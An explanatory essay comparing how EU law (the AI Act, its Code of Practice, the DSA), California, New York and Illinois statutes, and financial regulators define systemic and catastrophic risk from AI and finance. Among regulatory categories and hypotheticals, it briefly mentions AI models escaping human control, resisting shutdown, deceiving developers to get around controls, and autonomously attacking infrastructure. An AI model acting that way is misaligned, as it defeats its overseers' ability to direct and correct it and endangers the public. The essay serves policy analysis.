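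The choice of reading changes which risks count as systemic. Suppose attacks on power grids would cause 0.2 deaths a year if people used only older models and 2 deaths a year if they used the most advanced ones, while wrong medical advice from chatbots would cause 5 deaths a year whichever models people used. On the category reading, neither risk is systemic, because older models present both. On the level reading, only the grid attacks qualify, because only their death toll rises with the most advanced models. On the presence reading, both could qualify, since advanced models can write working code and fluent medical advice.

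The category reading would leave the Act with very little to regulate. Older models can already give some help with disinformation, hacking and weapons, so few of the dangers in Recital 110 would count. The presence reading would cover too much. If writing text were a high-impact capability, the definition would hardly distinguish advanced models from others, and Article 51's use of benchmarks and compute would make little sense. Hacker and colleagues add that the Code of Practice lists narrower capabilities, such as cyber offence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

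Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. It fits Article 3(2), because a combination of probability and severity can rise by degrees, and it fits Recital 110, where systemic risk increases with capability. Another good reason to favor the level reading is that it is the only one of the three that gives likelihood a substantial role in the definition. Under it, a model that makes a familiar attack much more probable would qualify even if the attack were no more severe.

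But this definition makes systemic risk depend on how much a new model increases risk compared with something else. In the hypothetical comparison, medical advice kills more people than grid attacks but still falls outside the definition. Assessors also need to know what to compare a new model with and how large an increase counts as significant, and the Act specifies neither.

Hacker and colleagues write of the "product" of probability and severity, but the word "combination" is ambiguous. A new model might make everyday mistakes rarer while making possible a disaster that older models could not have caused. Its expected loss could be the same as theirs even though extreme harm had become more likely. Recital 110 refers to effects on whole cities and communities, which suggests that such a change should count as a higher level of risk, but the text doesn't require it.

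### "Most advanced" and the "Union market"

Hacker and colleagues accept the level reading as the law, but they think the law is mistaken because smaller and older models can also cause widespread harm. One of their examples is "nudification", in which people use image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of others. Another is the recurring failure of ageing AI systems at banks. They see no reason to treat a harm as non-systemic just because a less advanced model caused it.

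Hacker and colleagues list several practical reasons for a narrow scope: a clear threshold is easy to apply, small companies avoid a disproportionate burden, and regulators can concentrate on the most likely sources of serious risk. But they would prefer the Act to state such limits openly as limits on who has duties, and to define systemic risk separately. A law could then acknowledge that an old model poses a systemic risk and still exempt its provider.

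There is also a practical reason to concentrate on the risk a new model adds. If attackers can already download an older model that gives the same help, requiring the new model's provider to assess that help will prevent few attacks. The risks of new models are also the least certain, because these models have no record of incidents. The argument about older models is strong for deliberate misuse, where attackers can choose their tools, but much weaker for harms that occur in ordinary use. If someone is turned down for a job because a model is biased, they are no better off because an older model was equally biased, and fixing the new model would help them directly.

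The requirement of a significant impact on the EU market can be read narrowly to mean economic impact, which would suit a law whose legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. But that reading could exclude a campaign of false information that seriously damages an election without measurably affecting trade.

Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader interpretation. They argue that the EU market is a legal construction that includes fundamental rights, and that Article 3(65) refers to market impact "due to" negative effects on those rights. They concede that the wording isn't conclusive, because it still requires separate proof of an impact on the market. They recommend adopting the broad interpretation in guidelines for now and eventually deleting the market-impact requirement.

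The requirement will make little difference for most of the catastrophes that worry legislators, since a pandemic or a long blackout in Europe would obviously disrupt the market. It matters more for harms to dignity or democracy, whose effects on the market are hard to trace. It also limits the definition geographically. A model sold in Europe might help someone black out a city on another continent, and a lawyer could argue that such a risk is systemic only if the damage reaches the EU market.

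### Appendix 1 of the Code of Practice

Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. The Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Appendix 1 of the Code expands the single sentence of Article 3(65) into a guide for identifying systemic risks.

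According to Hacker and colleagues, the appendix starts with the five areas of harm named in the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then lists the characteristics that make a risk systemic. The essential ones repeat the conditions in Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain.

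Six contributing characteristics describe risks that

- depend on the model's capabilities,
- depend on its reach,
- develop at high velocity,
- have compounding effects,
- are difficult to reverse, or
- have an asymmetric impact, as when a few people can harm a great many.

Most of the listed characteristics concern magnitude. A fast-moving attack leaves grid operators little time to limit the damage, and irreversible damage lasts longer. Asymmetric impact also affects likelihood, because an attack that needs only one determined person is more probable than one that needs a large organisation. None of the characteristics is itself a probability, but under the Code's recitals, signatories agree to interpret Appendix 1, in cases of doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm, under Article 3(2), and the definition of systemic risk.

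The last part of the appendix names four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps someone make or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.
- **Cyber offence:** the model helps someone carry out serious cyberattacks, such as the attack on the grid.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts what people believe or do, on a large scale or in decisions of great importance.

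Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory has to treat these four as systemic risks of its model, whatever its own process finds. For each one, it must then develop scenarios, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Likelihood matters only at the later steps, so a developer can't leave biological weapons out of its assessment on the ground that an attack is improbable.

Hacker and colleagues object that the four systemic risks listed in the Code of Practice leave out fundamental rights, apart from a limited overlap with manipulation. During the negotiations, some participants wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme risks to society. Others wanted equal attention to harms such as discrimination, which are more likely to occur soon and could affect many vulnerable people. Covering these harms would make providers' costs harder to predict. The list mostly favours the extreme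 risks. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the list gives priority to severity.

Harms to fundamental rights can still be identified as systemic risks under the other half of Measure 2.1. A signatory must list the risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic, drawing on all five areas of harm. It then analyses their nature and sources and identifies which are systemic. It must take account of earlier incidents and near misses, and of relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

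Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will give such risks much attention in practice, and they seem to be right. A provider can list discrimination, decide that its new model discriminates no more than older ones, and conclude on the level reading that the risk isn't systemic. The AI Office could make that harder by sending providers evidence of a particular bias, which signatories couldn't then ignore.

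### The Digital Services Act

The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" in another technology law. The Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online platforms and search engines, with its heaviest duties for those that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 lists four groups of systemic risks that these services must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
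- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The Digital Services Act never defines "systemic risk", but it explicitly requires platforms to consider the severity and probability of such risks when they assess them. The AI Act does define the term, though its definition barely mentions likelihood.

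The laws also select companies differently. The Digital Services Act uses reach alone, so a large platform keeps its duties even if a rival builds something more sophisticated. Under that Act, a risk also counts whether or not it affects the market. For these reasons, Hacker and colleagues think it identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They note that it concerns risks that spread from user to user, while the AI Act concerns risks that pass down the value chain from a model to the products built on it.

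Hacker and colleagues cite critics who say that an open list leaves the meaning of systemic risk subject to political pressure and to bargaining between regulators and platforms. The AI Act's definition at least gives a company some grounds to argue that a particular risk falls outside it.

Many services now come under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, because platforms and search engines have built AI models into their products. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a model embedded in a very large platform meets the AI Act's risk duties if the platform complies with the Digital Services Act, unless significant systemic risks appear that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that two separate assessments can miss what happens when a model and a platform combine. Their example is Grok, a model built into the social network X. People used Grok to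 produce sexual images of others without consent, and the images spread on X, so an assessment of either the model or the network alone would understate the harm.

### ESM3, a model of proteins

The Act's definitions work least well for a model that is highly advanced in one dangerous field and useless in most others, such as EvolutionaryScale's ESM3. A researcher supplies part of the information about a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. This makes it useful for designing vaccines and possibly pathogens.

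In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. An attacker has to complete every step, so the gains multiply. If a tool raised the chance of success at each of four steps from 50 to 75 per cent and left the rest unchanged, a completed attack would be about five times as likely.

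The evidence for such an increase is thin, though. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without any measurements. They also acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

The Act's rules on systemic risk probably don't apply to ESM3, because they cover only general-purpose models and ESM3 probably isn't one. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. They explain that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it an unusually wide range of abilities. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines include models of physical systems among their examples of models outside the scope.

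The text of the Act is less clear. Recital 98 suggests that a model shows significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Designing, completing and classifying proteins might also count as a "wide range of distinct tasks", although they all belong to biology. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

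The compute thresholds don't help either. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, about a ninth of the amount that triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Even that looks too high, because by the rule of thumb above, training 1.4 billion parameters on one pass through 771 billion tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The reported figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version falls below both thresholds and is the furthest from regulation. It also has the fewest barriers to misuse, because anyone can download it, while the larger versions run behind a service with safety filters.

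Annex XIII mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input and output, so the legislators evidently had some biological models in mind. It also refers to separate capability thresholds for each type, which would let the Commission compare ESM3 with other protein models instead of with chatbots. But Article 51 lets the Commission designate only general-purpose models, so ESM3 would have to qualify as one before the question of systemic risk arose.

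Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret generality more broadly, designate ESM3, and preferably also revise its guidelines. A more durable solution would be to amend Article 51 so that a model could qualify under Annex XIII without being general-purpose. The EU could also add such models to its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, though this would do little about misuse inside the EU. Amending Article 51 would best fit the two-part definition of risk, because generality measures neither the likelihood nor the magnitude of harm.

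### Discrimination on a large scale

Suppose thousands of employers use products built on the same advanced model to sort job applications, and the model tends to mark down older applicants. The bias spreads along the value chain, affects fundamental rights and reaches many people. It also affects the market, even in the narrow economic sense, because employers miss suitable workers. It is unclear whether the example meets the condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

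Hacker and colleagues review research with mixed findings on model size and bias. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias, which shows up in a model's associations, seems to grow with size in two well-known model families. In another large comparison, bias varied with the model and the context, and greater size did not guarantee fairness.

Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. Their main reason is that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. This is a plausible account of magnitude, but it depends more on reach than on capability. An older model used by ten thousand employers would do more harm than a more advanced one used by ten. Recital 110 supports their case by saying that systemic risk increases with reach and by naming harmful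 bias. But the definition still requires a link to capabilities, and a provider could reasonably dispute that link.

False statements by chatbots are even harder to classify as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues cite one comparison in which the rate of such errors fell from 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 29 per cent for GPT-4. If errors become less likely as models advance, the level of risk can rise only if each error does more harm, perhaps because it sounds more convincing and people act on it. Hacker and colleagues consider this at best a narrow basis for treating false statements as a systemic risk.

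### An older model overtaken by newer ones

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model's status can therefore change without any change to the model itself. In a 2025 statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3 among the most advanced models on the EU market. OpenAI has since released more capable models. If o3's capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models, its risks are no longer specific to high-impact capabilities, no matter how many people still use it.

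Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem. They add that if progress stalled and many models reached the same level, it would be unclear which were the most advanced.

However, a model's training compute doesn't change when a rival appears, so a model above 10^25 operations still falls under the presumption. Article 52 lets its provider rebut the presumption only with the original notification. Only providers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment, starting six months after the decision. An overtaken model could therefore fall outside the definition of systemic risk but keep the classification until the Commission raised the threshold, which would remove the classification from a whole generation of older models at once.

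As newer models appear, an old model may become less likely to contribute to harm, because attackers prefer the newer ones or because defenders have repaired the flaws it can find. The likelihood may also stay high, particularly if anyone can download the old model while the new ones run behind strict safeguards. The Commission might be able to keep such a model in the systemic-risk category by designating it under the Commission's wording on models with an equivalent impact. It would then have to justify the decision by what the model can still do and how many people use it, since the model's rank among other models would no longer be enough.

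## Catastrophic risk in United States state laws

The EU's definition of systemic risk describes the size of harm in words such as "significant" and "at scale". California, New York and Illinois set numerical thresholds. Their laws on the most advanced AI models define "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. None of the three laws sets a numerical threshold for likelihood.

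A court applying these laws would ask separately whether the harm would be large enough and whether it is likely enough, instead of multiplying its size by its likelihood. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of contributing to an incident that kills 40 people, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to one that kills 5,000. The expected losses are 4 and 0.5 deaths a year. Only the second model's risk can count as catastrophic, despite its smaller expected loss, because 40 deaths are too few to qualify. Even then, it counts only if a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material".

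### California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), was the first law of its kind in the country. The statute, which a database of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets several conditions for a catastrophic risk, and a risk must meet all of them:

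- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It is a risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage property worth over $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

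The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense. Under the statute, the conduct has to lead to harm above the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead presents the kinds of conduct as alternatives to that harm, which would make a model's escape from control a catastrophic risk even if it caused no harm.

This condition narrows the definition considerably. If an attacker uses a model to find flaws in a power grid's control software, then breaks in personally and causes a blackout that kills thousands, the attack probably falls outside the definition because it has human oversight and involves none of the listed weapons. The same attack can qualify if the model carries it out without supervision. The EU's Code of Practice treats both attacks as cyber offence.

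SB 53 also excludes risk from information that is already publicly accessible, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so a cyberattack that wiped $50 billion off a bank's market value but destroyed little property would not reach the law's floor for property damage.

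### What the definition is used for

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Neither figure measures risk, and a large developer has to assess its model even if the assessment finds no catastrophic risk.

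The definition mainly determines what developers have to assess and disclose. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk" and what safeguards it applies. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers face the civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

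SB 53 does not ban models that pose a catastrophic risk or set a maximum acceptable likelihood. A company could comply with the Act by publishing a framework that tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year, following it, and reporting honestly. The company might still be liable under ordinary negligence law, because SB 53 does not remove other legal duties.

### The stricter bills that came before

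SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 was intended to put them into law. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier version of SB 53 also required annual audits from 2030, but the final Act does not.

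New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the minimum for critical harm as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is a much stricter test of likelihood than "foreseeable".

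Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk.

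Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act uses the same definition. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of whether the developer has complied with the Act's transparency and framework rules. An auditor could approve a company that follows its own framework even if that framework tolerates a great deal of risk.

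| Law | Magnitude floor | Likelihood wording | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | "Unreasonable risk" | Those whose models used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses such a risk |
| New York RAISE Act before amendment | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk"; "probable consequence" | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Do not release a model that poses such a risk; keep a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours |
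| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Those with models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a framework and risk summaries; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | As in SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file an ownership statement |
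| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | As in New York, with annual audits; framework and audit duties start in January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have effectively set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in these states as well as elsewhere in the country.

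### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress could replace that standard by passing a law that pre-empts, or overrides, the state laws. It had not done so by early December 2026, when Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation on AI.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far been unsuccessful or incomplete. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that this order and the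 administration's later proposals are not statutes.

The closest federal counterpart to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It also covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. In November, Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would allow more protective state laws to remain in force.

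If a federal law and California's law define risk differently, it may be hard to decide which is more protective. Suppose the federal law set its threshold at 20 deaths but covered only "probable" harm. It would cover some smaller incidents that California's definition leaves out, but would miss the improbable disasters that California's is meant to cover.

### What "foreseeable", "material" and "unreasonable" require

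None of the three state laws defines "foreseeable" or "material". As in the EU's definition, an improbable harm can still be foreseeable. In its findings in SB 53, the California legislature names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns. A developer could hardly claim that nobody had thought of these risks, so "foreseeable" will exclude few of the risks that SB 53 was written to address.

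Any real test of likelihood must therefore come from the word "material". One way to interpret it comes from American securities law. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court applied this test to SB 53, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths could be material even if the same chance of 51 serious injuries was not. A court could instead require the same minimum likelihood for every harm above the floor. The securities test seems more sensible, because the floor does not distinguish 51 deaths from a million. But the test comes from a different field, and a California court would be free to reject it.

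The phrase "materially contribute" concerns how much the model helps cause the harm. An AI model that supplied one essential step in making a weapon could meet this condition even if the attacker did most of the work.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act use the word "unreasonable", which also makes the cost of precautions relevant, as the Hand formula does. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts often look at custom in negligence cases but do not treat common practice as a complete defence. They cite a 1932 case about a tug without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court still found a breach of duty after comparing the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo.

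A material risk, by contrast, remains material no matter how expensive it would be to reduce. This standard suits a disclosure law, because the public may want to know about a serious risk even if the developer has good reasons for taking it. A ban on all material risks would be much stricter than a ban on unreasonable ones, because it would apply regardless of the benefits.

### The Benzene decision

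Courts can interpret vague words about risk as requiring evidence of likelihood. The best-known American example is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly make it. OSHA did not estimate how many deaths the new limit would prevent.

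The Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe or healthful employment. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the leading opinion, read this to mean that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" that a stricter limit could reduce. He wrote that the risk clearly would not be significant if a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, but that a reasonable person might well consider it significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal.

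Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but did not require scientific certainty. OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. The dissenting justices objected that Congress had never asked for such a finding. In 1987, OSHA readopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with numerical estimates of the leukaemia deaths it would prevent.

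A court could interpret "material" in much the same way. If California's attorney general sued a developer for falsely stating that its model posed no catastrophic risk, the court might ask for evidence that the risk was likely enough to be material, as a federal court asked financial regulators about likelihood in the 2016 MetLife case. Such evidence would be harder to find than for benzene, because scientists could study workers who had breathed that chemical for years.

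The decision doesn't bind a California court applying a California statute, and there are good reasons to require less evidence under SB 53. OSHA wanted to impose an expensive limit on whole industries, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess risks and disclose the results. Making the attorney general prove the likelihood of a disaster before a developer had to assess it would also be circular, because the state would need the assessment to prove that likelihood.

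Stevens's odds are also hard to apply to catastrophes, because they describe one person's chance of dying. In a population of 300 million, a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident that kills a million people gives each person about a 1 in 300,000 yearly chance of dying in it. That is well below his example of a significant risk, but the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. A court would have to decide whether to use the likelihood of the incident or each person's chance of dying in it.

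### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI model, acting without supervision, attacks a chemical plant and seriously injures 49 people. The harm is below the statute's threshold of "more than 50" people, as it would be with 50 injuries. But the definition concerns risk, and the low number of injuries may have been luck. If the same attack would have injured 200 people on an ordinary working day, the model may well have posed a catastrophic risk.

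SB 53 is less clear about whether the developer must report the attack. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", but the law does not specify whether this harm must itself exceed the floor. The developer could argue that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when more than 50 occur. This argument wouldn't help if the injuries resulted from a loss of control over the model, because the developer must then report any death or bodily injury.

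A thousand frauds of $2 million each would cost their victims $2 billion, twice the property floor. But if a thousand criminals used the same model independently, each fraud would probably be a separate incident, far below the floor. If the criminals directed the model closely, the frauds would also fail the condition on human oversight. If a single model planned and ran the whole campaign by itself, the frauds would more plausibly count as one incident, but the statute does not define "incident".

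The single-incident rule can therefore exclude a near-certain loss of $2 billion a year spread across separate incidents, while including a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the same amount in one attack, if that chance is material. A sudden disaster may deserve extra weight, but it makes no difference to fraud victims whether others lost their money in the same incident.

The exclusion for public information is meant for harm that a search engine would have enabled anyway. The information must be accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion applies if an AI model gives a terrorist instructions that are already on a public web page. It probably does not apply if the model collects fragments from fifty technical papers, fills the gaps and corrects the terrorist's mistakes, because no public source offers help in a similar form. The exclusion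 covers only information, so it does not apply when a model carries out a well-known kind of cyberattack by itself.

This rule compares a model with ordinary public sources, so a developer is not excused by showing that a rival's model gives the same instructions. On the level reading of the EU's definition, by contrast, a new model's risk is systemic only if it is significantly higher than the risk from less advanced models. California's baseline is easier to apply because it does not change each time a company releases a model, although the distinction between public sources and model output will become less clear if people post AI-written instructions on ordinary websites.

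The last case is a serious breach that causes little damage. Suppose a model acting alone breaks into a power grid's control system and cuts off a city's power. The outage could have lasted weeks, but the operators restore power within minutes and nobody is hurt. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, would count the break-in as an incident. Under SB 53, the developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 also makes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury.

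This is a serious weakness in the reporting rules. Disasters are so rare that past ones provide little evidence of how likely another is. Breaches that nearly became disasters are therefore some of the best evidence available, but state officials may never hear about them. Developers would still have good reason to include such a breach in their next risk assessment, because they would find it difficult to call a repeat unforeseeable.

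### Arguments for and against a numerical floor

With a numerical floor, developers and courts know how severe a harm must be for the law to cover it. They can count deaths more easily than they can agree on what is "significant", and Hochul's complaint about the original RAISE Act shows that governors value specific wording. A common number also lets developers prepare one assessment for all three states. A high floor focuses developers on the worst outcomes, which few companies would study unprompted because victims and governments would bear most of the harm.

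Any numerical limit, including a speed limit, separates cases that hardly differ, such as 50 serious injuries and 51. This matters less here because crossing the threshold doesn't trigger a ban. A stronger objection to the threshold is that estimates of harm from AI are often too rough for such a precise line. If an analyst thinks an attack could kill anywhere from 5 to 500 people, the definition requires an estimate of how likely more than 50 casualties would be, and the statute gives no minimum for that likelihood.

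The choice of what to count is also debatable. Discrimination and damage to elections do not count, however many people they affect. The two floors imply a dollar value for a life, which the legislature never defended. The dollar floor also does not rise with prices. At 3 per cent annual inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

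Defining likelihood in words, rather than as a number such as a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, is reasonable for now. Nobody can yet measure such a probability reliably for an AI model, and a developer could avoid a law with a numerical limit by producing an estimate just below it. The drawback of using words is that two developers with identical models can disagree about whether either poses a catastrophic risk, and both can publish their answers in good faith.

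## How financial regulators define and designate systemic risk

The state laws describe likelihood with words such as "material". Financial regulators faced a similar difficulty after the crisis of 2007–08, and they mostly dealt with it by considering likelihood and magnitude separately. They choose which firms to supervise most strictly based on how much damage a firm's failure would do. They consider the likelihood of failure later, when they decide how much protection each firm needs.

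The crisis also produced the standard official definition of systemic risk. In April 2009, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies asked for guidelines on how to tell whether a financial institution, market or instrument was systemically important. The response was *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), written by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators. The guidance defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and has the potential for "serious negative consequences for the real economy", meaning the production and sale of goods and services.

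Each condition excludes some events. If house prices fall and families spend less, the economy may suffer badly, but this is not a systemic event unless it also disrupts a financial service, for example because banks have lost so much on mortgages that they stop lending. A one-day exchange closure that does not affect businesses outside finance fails the second condition.

The EU adopted a similar definition in 2010, when it created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for threats to its financial system. As Hacker and colleagues quote it, Article 2(c) of the Board's founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system with the potential for serious negative consequences "for the internal market and the real economy". Neither official definition sets a minimum likelihood. The word "potential" requires only that serious damage be possible, much like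 "can be propagated" in the AI Act.

Scholars have given probability a larger role. Hacker and colleagues quote Kaufman and Scott (2003), who defined systemic risk as "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", rather than in its parts. They also cite a definition from an article by the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz (2008): the probability that an event will set off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

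Two dangers can rank differently under these definitions. One might be a 1 in 50 yearly chance of a financial breakdown that costs 1 per cent of a country's annual output, and the other a 1 in 500 yearly chance of one that costs 20 per cent. The first is ten times as great if systemic risk means the probability of a breakdown, but the second is twice as great if it means the expected loss. The official definitions don't rank the two, since both could count as serious.

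### Contagion and common exposure

A whole system can break down in two main ways, and an example with three banks shows the difference. Each bank has €100 billion of assets and €5 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything.

In the first case, called contagion, Bank A makes bad property loans and fails. Bank B had lent A €20 billion and gets back only €14 billion. The €6 billion loss exceeds B's capital, so B fails too. Bank C had lent B €20 billion, suffers the same loss and also fails, although it never dealt with A or made a property loan.

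In the second case, the banks haven't lent to one another, but each holds €30 billion of similar mortgages. When those mortgages lose a fifth of their value, each bank loses €6 billion, and all three fail in the same week because of this common exposure. A limit on lending between banks, which would have prevented the contagion in the first case, wouldn't have prevented these failures.

Common exposure mainly changes the likelihood of a joint failure. If three banks each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year and the causes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If only a fall in the mortgage market can make any of them fail, and it makes them all fail together, the chance is 1 in 100. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would find the same 1 in 100 chance in both cases and miss the 10,000-fold difference in the likelihood of joint failure.

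Schwarcz's definition fits contagion better, because it requires a chain of losses. Kaufman and Scott's definition covers both cases, as does the guidance from the IMF, BIS and FSB, who point out that individually small institutions can matter collectively because they get into difficulty at the same time. The two mechanisms can also combine. If a failing bank sells its bonds in a hurry, their price drops, and other banks holding the same bonds lose money even if they never lent to it.

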